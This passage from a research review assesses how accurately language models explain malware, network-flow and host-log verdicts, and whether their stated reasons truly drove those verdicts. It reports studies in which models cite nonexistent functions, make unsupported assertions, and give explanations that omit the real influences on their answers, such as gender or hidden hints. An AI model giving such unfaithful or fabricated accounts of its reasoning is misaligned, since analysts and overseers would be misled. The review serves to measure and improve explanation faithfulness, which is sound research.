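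| Model | Evidence F1 | Cited functions exist | Cited functions support the claim | Behavior F1 | Malware type F1 | Harmless apps dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 69% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.12 | 93% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.19 | 78% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 87% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 91% | 92% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 48% |
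| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 90% | 87% | 0.61 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 89% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 88% |

Every model cited some functions that were not in its input. A text search would catch these fabricated references. They became more common for most models when Zheng and colleagues removed the information about which functions call each other. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of cited functions that were in the input fell from 90% to 75%.

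The evidence score is low even though the matching rule is fairly lenient. The action counts for 0.6, the asset for 0.3 and the target for 0.1, and a triplet needs 0.8 to match. An explanation therefore has to get the action and asset right, but it could name the wrong target, such as the recipient of stolen data, and still get credit.

LLM judges decided that the cited functions usually supported the claims, at least for the stronger models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models understand single functions but can't combine them into the right evidence. The answer key may also contribute to the gap. Many apps share one report about their whole malware family, and that report may describe behavior in code that the apps download later and the models never saw.

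Zheng and colleagues also read the explanations that all seven models gave for 50 malicious apps. They assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the reasoning went wrong:

- **Missing decisive evidence (34.5%).** A model reported encryption and a download but overlooked the fake banking pages and the theft of financial data. It called the banking malware a generic trojan.
- **Misreading evidence (3.7%).** An app imitated Instagram's login page and sent the passwords to an attacker. The model saw a web page with ordinary advertising and analytics software and called the app benign.
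- **Failing to connect evidence (23.6%).** A model found that an app stole credentials and monitored notifications. It didn't recognize that the notifications contained one-time passwords, which the attacker needed to take money from the stolen accounts.
- **Choosing the wrong threat type (35.6%).** A model found the hidden downloads and remote control in an app but gave too little weight to its use of an exploit to gain control of the phone.
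- **Unsupported extrapolation (2.6%).** A model interpreted WorkManager, a standard Android tool for scheduling background tasks, as a channel for an attacker's commands.

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures, not of all explanations. The last figure understates how often models imagine behavior, because an explanation that missed the decisive evidence and also invented a behavior would count only under the first heading. The sample contained only malicious apps, although the WorkManager example comes from a harmless one.

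The results for harmless apps suggest a larger problem. Six of the seven models recognized only 36% to 60% of them as harmless and called the rest malicious. There were at most 25 such apps, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

### Why similar wording does not show that an explanation is true

Some researchers score an explanation by its similarity to a reference text. BLEU measures how many of the explanation's word sequences also appear in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference the explanation reproduces. A third method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces from each text, so different words with similar meanings can still match.

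Suppose the reference is "The program sends saved passwords to a remote server". ROUGE-1 recall is the share of those nine words that an explanation contains.

| Explanation | True? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never sends saved passwords to a remote server. | No | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| It uploads stolen credentials over the network. | Yes | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

Comparing embeddings should give the second explanation a high score, because it means much the same as the reference. But it can also give a high score to two texts on the same subject that contradict each other, or that differ only in an address or the name of an algorithm.

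Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, used all three kinds of score. They trained several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to explain why a conventional classifier rated Windows files as malicious or benign. They generated the reference texts with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a file contributed to its rating.

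On 50 test files, the fully trained version scored 0.017 on BLEU, 0.149 on ROUGE-1 and 0.754 on embedding similarity. Gravereaux and Islam attribute the low BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores to the many valid ways of phrasing an explanation, and conclude from the embedding similarity that the models captured the meaning. However, all the explanations cover similar topics, such as file headers and strings, so even an explanation of the wrong file might get a high similarity score. Gravereaux and Islam don't report scores for such mismatched explanations, and they didn't check the models' explanations against the files.

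One explanation they print contains the kind of error that these scores can miss. It lists a header feature among those that made the file look more malicious, then describes the same feature as a possible sign of clean content. The references also cover only the classifier's reasons, so an analyst could not learn what the program does even from a perfect copy of them.

The study has no measure of truth, so it can't measure how often similarity and truth diverge. Zheng and colleagues avoided BERTScore, another similarity measure, on the grounds that it favors similar wording over correct causes. Some recent work scores claims or evidence instead. *MARS* (2026) applies rules to a model's claims, and *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) has an LLM judge rate how closely a conclusion rests on specific code. The judge scores agreement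 with a reference description separately, so a description that matches the reference can still lose points if the code doesn't support it.

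## How accurate explanations of network and host logs are

Explanations of logs are easier to check than explanations of program code, because logs list events with exact times, addresses and file names. A checker can split an explanation into separate statements and compare each one with the log. Some statements misquote the log, while others quote it correctly but draw a wrong conclusion. In the Word document example, the wrong address is a misquotation. Giving the right address but concluding from it that the attacker had copied files would be an error of the second kind. In studies that separate the two errors, wrong or unsupported conclusions are much more common than misquotations.

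### Explanations of network flows

Many organizations store network traffic as flow records. Each record lists a connection's addresses, ports, protocol, duration, and packet and byte counts, but not the data the two computers exchanged. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) can label such a record malicious, usually without giving a reason in words.

*Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3 classify flow records, and examined some of Llama 3's explanations. Both models performed close to guessing or worse. The explanations were convincing and mostly matched the values in the records, but their reasoning was poor.

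In one explanation, Llama 3 misidentified protocol 139, the Host Identity Protocol, as NetBIOS, a Windows networking service that uses port 139. It also treated a port number of 0 as a sign of an attack, although some protocols, such as ICMP, don't use ports. In another explanation, it correctly identified a domain name lookup but placed a Japanese IP address in China.

The corrections are not fully reliable either. Houssel and colleagues say Llama 3 was wrong to interpret application protocol number 7 as HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web traffic, but then credit it with correctly recognizing the same traffic as HTTP.

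The group measured these errors a year later. Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, gave GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the records of 50 malicious flows. The prompt stated that a NIDS had flagged the flow and asked the model to explain why, citing specific values. Two experts inspected the explanations. The incorrect ones fell into three categories:

| Category | Example | Problem |
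|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Time-to-live values of 254 and 255 are suspiciously high | The values are missing from the record or differ from it |
| Inconsistent reference to a feature | The presence of packets of 256 to 512 bytes is unusual | The model misunderstands the field, which counts such packets and can be zero |
| Misinterpretation of a value | Source port 54611 is not commonly used for legitimate traffic | Software routinely picks such ports for outgoing connections |

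The hallucination and misinterpretation categories overlap. A second example of hallucination, a claim that source port 50879 is rare in legitimate traffic, is almost the same as the example of misinterpretation.

Houssel and colleagues scored each explanation on three measures. Feature consistency requires the explanation to use the record's values and their definitions correctly. Factual consistency requires it to contain no invented or false information, such as a wrong unit conversion. Correctness requires every argument in it to be a valid interpretation of the record.

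| Model | Prompt | Feature consistency | Factual consistency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Basic | 96% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | With context | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3 | Basic | 84% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | With context | 100% | 90% | 36% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 almost always cited the features correctly, but 60% of its explanations contained at least one invalid argument. This measure is strict because one invalid argument makes the whole explanation count as a failure. One explanation printed in the paper makes eight arguments. If every explanation made eight, and all arguments were equally and independently likely to be valid, each would have about an 89% chance of being valid (0.40^(1/8)).

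For the second prompt, Houssel and colleagues added field definitions, protocol names, and information about the IP addresses, including their location, reputation and earlier connections. Both models then cited features correctly every time. GPT-4's correct explanations rose from 20 to 40 out of 50, while Llama 3's rose from 13 to 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama 3 still got some time conversions wrong and didn't use the earlier connections. The researchers added all the context at once, so the results don't show which part helped.

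### When a field in the log is misleading

Houssel and colleagues' main example shows how an accurate quotation can lead to a false conclusion. The record gives the flow's duration as 4,294,920 milliseconds, or about 71.6 minutes. GPT-4 cited this figure with both prompts and treated it as a sign of a long-lasting connection that an attacker might be using.

The same record gives a duration of 47 milliseconds for the traffic in each direction, and includes enough information to test both figures. According to the record, one computer sent 1,247 bytes at an average rate of 200,000 bits per second.

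- Over 47 milliseconds: 1,247 × 8 / 0.047 = about 212,000 bits per second
- Over 71.6 minutes: 1,247 × 8 / 4,295 = about 2.3 bits per second

The flow therefore almost certainly lasted 47 milliseconds. The longer figure looks like a counter error. A 32-bit microsecond counter returns to zero after about 4,294,967 milliseconds, and the recorded duration is 47 milliseconds less than that.

With the added context, GPT-4 wrote both that the connection was very long and that it moved a lot of data in a short time. An analyst could have noticed this contradiction without knowing anything about counters.

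The experts may have missed this problem. Houssel and colleagues give an example of a factual error in which a model converts 4,294,964 milliseconds to 43 minutes instead of 71. The millisecond value is only 3 below the same limit, so it probably comes from the same fault. If the experts accepted arguments based on such durations, the correctness scores are too high.

Both explanations are also wrong about the connection's TCP flags, which mark events such as its start and end. The record combines the flags of all the packets into one number, 27. GPT-4 described the combination of start and end flags as suspicious, but any normally completed connection has both. Under the strict rule for correctness, the explanation that the paper presents as improved should fail.

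The study covers only malicious flows, so it doesn't show how the models explain false alarms. The prompt also gave the models little opportunity to answer that nothing in the record looked suspicious. It is a separate question whether the features a model cites are the ones that led the NIDS to flag the flow.

### Explanations of host logs

Host logs record what programs do on a computer, such as the files they open and the processes they start. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditBench, a test set built from 51 scenarios on Linux and Windows, 15 of them harmless. The researchers recorded 25 scenarios themselves and took the other 26 from OpTC, a public collection of logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

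The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four tasks. In alert triage, the model decides whether an alert indicates a real attack. The other three tasks are detecting persistence (ways to keep access to a machine), lateral movement (moving to another machine) and exfiltration (taking data out).

An LLM judge scored the explanations in two steps:

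1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reference paragraph for each scenario from the ATT&CK description of the technique and the researchers' record of the attack.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each explanation with that paragraph and gave it a score from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to reward genuine attack behavior and details, such as the names of malicious files, and to penalize contradictions and irrelevant details from harmless activity.

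| Task | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 3.79 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.34 | Llama 4 Maverick, 4.27 |
| Lateral movement | 4.64 | GPT-5 mini, 4.00 | GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, 5.00 |
| Persistence | 4.42 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.00 | Llama 4 Maverick, 5.00 |
| Exfiltration | 4.23 | GPT-5 mini, 3.67 | Llama 4 Maverick, 5.00 |

To test the judge, two of the researchers rated 30 explanations. Their agreement with each other was only 0.409, measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.575. In both comparisons, 28 of the 30 pairs of ratings were within one point, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are near the top of the scale. The judge's scores averaged 0.2 points lower than the researchers', so it probably didn't inflate the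 results. The check supports the general level of the scores but not small differences between models or tasks.

The judge also compared each explanation with the reference paragraph rather than with the log. It could miss a wrong process number or time if the paragraph didn't mention it. The scores therefore mainly measure whether a model described the right attack.

Anand and colleagues scored only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly detected, which excludes the cases in which a model was most likely to misinterpret the logs. GPT-5's perfect score for lateral movement is based on very few explanations, because it found only two of 24 instances in the main tests.

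### False alarms and suspicious names

The models also explained many attacks that had not happened. In alert triage on the OpTC logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized all five attacks but flagged 116 of 145 harmless sections of log as malicious. GPT-5 also recognized all five and flagged 12 harmless sections. An analyst using Gemini 2.5 Pro would mostly read explanations of false alarms, which the quality scores do not cover.

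Anand and colleagues read the models' reasoning for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared, and checked its factual claims against the logs. In 18 of the 19, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, processes or tasks. In 17, it also cited the order of events, such as which program had started another.

One of these false alarms concerned a scheduled task named clear_logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the task's name as part of "the most damning evidence". GPT-5 wrote that the task ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat with the privileges of the Windows system account, and that the file's name implied it deleted security logs.

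These details are in the log, so searching it would confirm them. Attackers delete logs to hide their tracks, but administrators also delete old logs to free disk space. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to know who created the task, what it deleted and whether it ran regularly, and the task's name doesn't include any of this information.

In another case, GPT-5 mini inferred credential or keystroke theft partly from the file names login_keys_64bit.bat and popup_keys_64bit.bat. Again, the names were real and the activity was harmless.

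Four of the 19 are less clear because they involve actions, such as turning off system integrity checks, that some security teams would want to investigate even though DARPA labeled the activity benign. The 19 are also a small part of the total. Another 350 false alarms came from only one or two models, and names may have played a smaller role in those.

Reliance on names would also fit the sandbox results, in which newer models overlooked malicious changes to files with ordinary-looking paths. Names are unreliable evidence because attackers can easily choose ordinary ones and administrators can choose alarming ones. Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the models.

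A model can also recognize an attack but blame the wrong person. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark of invented company records, includes a phone call in which an attacker tricks an employee to gain access to an account. All ten models recognized the attack, but only two concluded that the account holder was the victim and not the perpetrator. This is a single case, but such a mistake could lead a company to discipline the victim.

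### Errors and omissions in incident summaries

An incident summary combines many events into one account. It can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because it may leave out something important. Checking each statement against the log doesn't reveal omissions, so the checker also needs a list of what the summary should contain.

According to *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) shows that summaries written by a model alone often omit key details and introduce factual errors, while those produced with human involvement are more reliable.

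*LODESTONE* (2026) gives examples of omissions. It compares a specialized investigation system, also called LODESTONE, with general-purpose agents that search the logs and a collection of threat articles on their own. In a MedusaLocker ransomware case, the best agent identified the ransomware and the scheduled task that kept it running, but one of its reports described the search for files to encrypt only indirectly and the other left it out. The best pipeline of separate tools omitted the ransom notes and the extensions of the encrypted files, which would have helped an analyst find the damage.

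Across all cases, the best agent scored 57% for its descriptions of the attacks, while LODESTONE scored 82%. However, technical errors in the first few steps kept the agent from submitting a report in 16 of 54 runs, and each missing report counted as empty. If the 57% is a simple average over all runs, the 38 reports it did submit averaged about 81% (57 × 54 / 38). Most of the gap would then come from failed runs rather than poor reports, though the failed runs may have involved harder cases.

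*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) checks reports claim by claim. Versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen wrote six reports on the contents of Android phones in two cases, one using public data and the other a physical device.

| Case | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 547 | 416 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
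| Physical device | 48 | 8 | 38 | 1 | 1 |

The evidence contradicted only four of the 595 claims and neither supported nor contradicted another 163. The paper counts both groups as hallucinations and reports a rate of 23.4% for the public case, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true. The very different results for the two cases show how much the rate can depend on the available evidence, although the 48 claims in the smaller case are too few for a precise estimate.

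Models often make definite claims when the necessary record is missing. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet on questions about the sources that AI agents referred to in their saved logs. Sonnet answered a retrieval question correctly in all 64 control cases. In 28 cases that depended on a record the researchers had withheld, it made 26 unsupported assertions.

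Missing logs can cause more failures than invented reasoning. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system that traces alerts back to the attacker's point of entry in real company networks. Human reviewers confirmed more than 96% of the results in a sample of 980 cases. Expired logs caused 61.8% of the failures, irrelevant log entries 33.8%, and hallucinated judgments 3.6%. But success meant finding the right entry point, so a false statement elsewhere in the explanation would not have counted as a failure.

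Phan and colleagues report that their own system reduced the share of unsupported claims in incident reports from 32% to 8%. They call the share of supported claims "faithfulness", but it doesn't measure whether a report names the evidence that determined a verdict. The evidence also includes another model's estimate of how far the attack has progressed, so a report can repeat an error in that estimate and still count as fully supported.

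In 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, described a test of report writing by language models. The group had found that models given raw notes produced polished reports that often contained significant inaccuracies. The test used notes from a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a fictional incident. The group avoided real forensic reports because their timestamps and file paths are hard to check by hand. Alert explanations are also full of timestamps and file paths.

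When the team edited several reports in one session, material from one report appeared in another, even after the team had deleted the original notes. In an alert explanation, the same error could put one customer's malicious address in another customer's incident. The models also made irrelevant recommendations and, when prompted to proofread, reported grammar mistakes that weren't there.

The Cisco Talos team used separate sessions and narrower prompts to produce a sample report. Three reviewers praised it without knowing that a model had written most of it. Cisco Talos presents this as a test of writing quality and gives no rate of factual errors. Good writing is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team's earlier, inaccurate reports also looked polished.

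## Whether an explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict

An explanation can contain only true statements and still misrepresent why the model reached its verdict. Suppose a model corrects every error in the Word document example and now writes that the activity is malicious because Word started PowerShell with an encoded command and PowerShell then connected to 192.0.2.10. The log records both events. The analyst changes only the time in the log, from 03:12 to 14:12, and asks again, and the verdict becomes "benign". If repeated runs give the same results, the verdict depended on the time, which the explanation doesn't mention.

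An analyst who trusted this explanation would expect the model to catch the same attack in the afternoon, but the model would miss it. Accuracy scores such as AuditBench's don't measure what determined the verdict, so they can't reveal this problem.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. The corrected explanation is incomplete because it omits the time. The original was unsound because it called the time decisive when the verdict didn't depend on it.

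Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured a case of incomplete explanation in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and in 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

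### Two removal tests

A removal test checks how much a verdict depends on the evidence that the explanation cites. Let p(v | x) be the probability that the model gives verdict v when it receives evidence x. The tester measures this probability three times: with all the evidence, without the cited part, and with only the cited part.

- Comprehensiveness = p(v | all evidence) − p(v | all evidence except the cited part)
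- Sufficiency = p(v | all evidence) − p(v | cited part only)

If the cited evidence determined the verdict, removing it should lower the verdict's probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only that evidence should lower the probability very little, so a good sufficiency score is close to zero.

Suppose a model calls the Word alert malicious with a probability of 0.95 and cites the connection to 192.0.2.10 as its reason. Without the record of that connection, the probability is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The model would almost always have given the same verdict without the connection, so the cited connection wasn't necessary for the verdict.

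The connection may still have influenced the verdict. Removing it lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, which about halved the odds, from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1. The rest of the log may also be enough for the verdict on its own, so that removing any single item would change little. Measuring sufficiency helps to distinguish this case from one where the connection had little influence.

| Probability with only the connection | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
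|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.02 | The connection is enough for the verdict, and so is the rest of the log |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | The verdict rested mainly on something the explanation left out |

A good sufficiency score can also be meaningless. If the model assigns a probability of 0.92 to "malicious" even when the log is empty, almost any cited item will seem sufficient. The tester therefore needs to know the probability it assigns when given an empty log or randomly chosen entries.

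Many commercial services don't reveal a model's probabilities. The tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the verdicts, but detecting a small difference takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version, a difference between 95 and 90 "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance. The model's stated confidence doesn't solve this, because it may not match how often the model gives that verdict.

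### The objection that removal creates unnatural evidence

Deleting the record that Word started PowerShell leaves a PowerShell process that no program appears to have started. The model may change its verdict because the log looks damaged, which would make the deleted record seem more important in the test than it was. The test can also lead to underestimating the record's importance, because encoded commands often come from malicious documents and the model may reconstruct the missing record from what remains.

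A tester can instead replace the record with a realistic alternative, such as one in which the company's software installer started PowerShell. Matton and colleagues take this approach, using GPT-4o to rewrite each question so that one fact has a different but plausible value. Earlier tests mostly deleted words or replaced them at random.

Replacement has problems too, because the new value is also evidence. Changing the parent program from Word to the installer gives the model a reason to answer "benign", while changing it to Excel might make no difference. Matton and colleagues removed facts from medical questions rather than changing them, because the effect of changing a test result is hard to judge. They acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated. In a log, for example, changing the parent program might require changing the command line, file path and user account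 as well.

The objection is strongest when the deletion itself gives the model a reason for its new verdict. If the deletion would make the evidence look more suspicious but the verdict changes to "benign", the damage to the log is unlikely to have caused the change.

### The industrial control study

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, ran removal tests on explanations of security verdicts. The evidence was Modbus traffic, the messages sent between control equipment in power grids and factories. They reduced each message to a short line of text with six fields: direction, function code (the type of command), device group, length, time since the previous message, and any error code. Each field and its value together counted as one token, such as "FC:129" for function code 129.

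GPT-4o produced both the verdict and the explanation, but in separate calls:

1. The first call received the message and labeled it normal or critical. It also returned a confidence value and a one-sentence reason.
2. The second call had a different prompt and received the message and the finished verdict. It copied the tokens that supported the verdict, named the types of risk, and proposed one change to a token that should reverse the verdict. It couldn't change the verdict itself.

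The explanation is therefore not a record of how the first call reached its verdict. It can still match the real reasons if both calls respond to the same features of the message. To test whether they do, Kong and colleagues altered the messages and sent them back to the first call. The same method works when a language model explains an alert from another detector, as long as the tester reruns that detector on the altered input.

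The verdicts were about 98% accurate on both public datasets. These are the results for the explanations:

| Test | All messages | Critical | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited tokens appear verbatim in the message | 100% | not given | not given |
| Verdict stays the same with only the cited tokens | 95.64% | not given | not given |
| Verdict changes without the cited tokens | 73.15% | 95.27% | 44.19% |
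| Verdict changes after the proposed edit | 23.43% | not given | not given |

The second row is the sufficiency test, which also required that the stated confidence not fall. The third row is the comprehensiveness test, which Kong and colleagues call necessity. They credit both measures to ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Their main results count changed verdicts instead of comparing probabilities, because GPT-4o writes its confidence as a number in its answer and they did not check that number against how often the model was right.

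Removing the cited tokens almost always changed critical verdicts, so those tokens clearly mattered. Normal verdicts changed less than half the time. One likely reason is that a message can be normal because it contains nothing suspicious, and deleting a few ordinary tokens doesn't change that.

Unnatural inputs may explain some of the changes from normal to critical. The sample prompt for the first call classes malformed function codes as critical, so a normal message could become critical only because its function code is missing. Changes from critical to normal go the other way, so this objection does little to weaken the 95.27% figure.

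The prompts partly cause the agreement between verdicts and explanations. The first call's prompt describes the kinds of tokens that should raise suspicion, and the second call must cite such tokens when they occur. A model explaining an ordinary alert has no such list and has far more evidence to choose from.

Kong and colleagues also don't report what happens when they remove the same number of random tokens. Confidence fell by an average of 0.084 when the explanation cited one token, 0.148 when it cited two and 0.200 when it cited three. Three tokens are half the message, so some of the effect may come from how many tokens they removed rather than which ones.

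The confidence figures are also inconsistent. The average fall is 0.162, but the quartiles are about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.38. By the paper's definition, no fall can be negative, so a quarter of the values must be at least 0, a quarter at least 0.13, and so on. The average must therefore be at least (0 + 0.13 + 0.25 + 0.38) / 4 = 0.19. The counts of changed verdicts don't have this problem.

### Why verbatim citation does not prove faithfulness

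The 100% match shows that the second call didn't fabricate any of the tokens it cited. It doesn't show whether those tokens influenced the verdict, because a program that copied tokens at random would get the same score.

A model can pick real evidence to fit a verdict it already has. Kong and colleagues found no explanation whose evidence pointed against its verdict, but picking evidence this way would produce the same result.

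The proposed edits were a harder test, because the second call had to predict what would reverse the verdict. More than three quarters of its proposals failed. Some may have failed because several tokens supported the verdict and the edit could change only one. Still, an analyst who relied on these proposals to learn which changes would reverse the verdict would usually be misled.

### What general research has found

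Research on other subjects had already shown that the reasons models give for their answers aren't always the real ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a feature of the question biased models' answers, the models justified those answers without mentioning it. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning that Claude models wrote before answering, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on that text. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied between tasks and models.

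Matton and colleagues extended such tests to the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a candidate's age. They compare two quantities for each concept:

- **Causal effect:** how much the model's answers shift when the concept changes. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distribution of answers stays the same and grows as the two distributions move apart.
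- **Explanation-implied effect:** how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each concept affects the verdict and how often the explanations mention it. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly mention concepts with little effect.

One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused further treatment. The table shows three of the concepts and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

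| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations never cited the concept with the largest effect, and the score for the question was −0.27. Across 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models.

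Newer reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps can also omit factors that influenced the answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young, in which the faithfulness of 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did.

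Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews several studies that found them more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. *Lie to Me* notes that one of these comparisons tested only a single kind of hint.

Analysts can adapt some of these methods to a single alert. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a statement in the reasoning with its negation. If the answer doesn't change, the statement was irrelevant to it. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the facts cited as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

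### Tests on phishing emails and malware

Few studies have applied removal or counterfactual tests to explanations of phishing emails, malware or alerts. Two that have are *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) and *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models* (Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, 2026), but they measure something slightly different from faithfulness.

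Kuikel and colleagues hid some of the words in 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails to measure how much each word affected the model's verdict and its explanation. They compared the two patterns using a score called CC-SHAP, which is 1 if the words had the same relative influence on both.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing emails | Phishing emails recognized | Legitimate emails recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
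| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models scored high on consistency but detected only 8 and 6 of the 20 phishing emails, while WizardLM-2 scored low on consistency but detected 16. With so few emails, these detection rates are rough estimates. A high CC-SHAP score doesn't mean that the explanation states the right reason, because a suspicious link could influence both the verdict and the wording of an explanation that mentions only the sender.

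Wang and colleagues asked five open-weight models to point out the malicious code in 196 PowerShell scripts. They removed the code each model pointed out and submitted the scripts to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 security products. On average, 40.3% of the products had flagged the original scripts. After removal, this share fell by 23.3 to 27.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

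This shows that the models often found code that security products also consider malicious. It doesn't show that the code determined the models' own verdicts, because VirusTotal, not the models, rescored the scripts. The amount of code removed also matters. Removing the code cited by gpt-oss-20b caused the largest fall, but that code made up 29.4% of the lines. The code cited by Llama 3.3 made up only 14.7%, and removing it caused a fall just 1.4 points smaller. Sending the shortened scripts back to the models would test whether the cited code determined their verdicts.

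*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which studies the related task of triaging money-laundering alerts, suggests that systems can improve on such tests. It checks explanations by changing the facts of a case, and with these checks the score for faithfulness under evidence removal rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The score partly reflects whether the model updates its stated reasons and citations when evidence is removed, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of changed verdicts in the Modbus study.

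### Computing the verdict from the claims

Instead of testing whether the stated reasons determined the verdict, a system can calculate the verdict from them. *MARS* does this for Windows and Linux programs. A language model reads the evidence and returns a list of claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then turns the claims into a score:

- Value of a claim = category weight × severity multiplier
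- Score of the program = sum of the values of all its claims

The multipliers for severities 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The developers set the weights by hand. Suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2 and possible persistence has 2.0, while a sign that the program is harmless has −1.5. Here is the calculation for three invented claims:

| Claim | Category weight | Severity | Value |
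|---|---|---|---|
| The program can install itself as a service that starts with Windows | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 × 1.25 = 2.5 |
| It imports functions that write into other programs' memory | 2.2 | 3 | 2.2 × 1 = 2.2 |
| It has a trusted publisher's signature | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 × 0.75 = −1.125 |

The score is 2.5 + 2.2 − 1.125 = 3.575. A program counts as benign if its score is below a lower threshold, malicious if its score is at least twice that threshold, and suspicious in between. The developers tuned the lower threshold separately for each model on 197 other programs. It is 3.025 for GLM-5.2, so this program would count as suspicious. The same score would count as benign with Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold of 6.1 and as malicious with Qwen3.5-397B's threshold of 1.75. In practice, each model would also produce its own claims, so the score itself could differ.

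With this design, readers can test a claim's effect by removing it and recalculating the score. Without the claim about the service, the score is 1.075 and the program is benign under every model's threshold.

### The cost in accuracy

*MARS* compares this method with direct verdicts on 1,195 programs, about half of them malicious. Each of six models received the same evidence for both methods. For malicious programs, a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious" counted as correct. The table covers the programs for which both methods returned a usable answer, between 1,154 and 1,183 per model.

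| Model | Direct verdict | Verdict from claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

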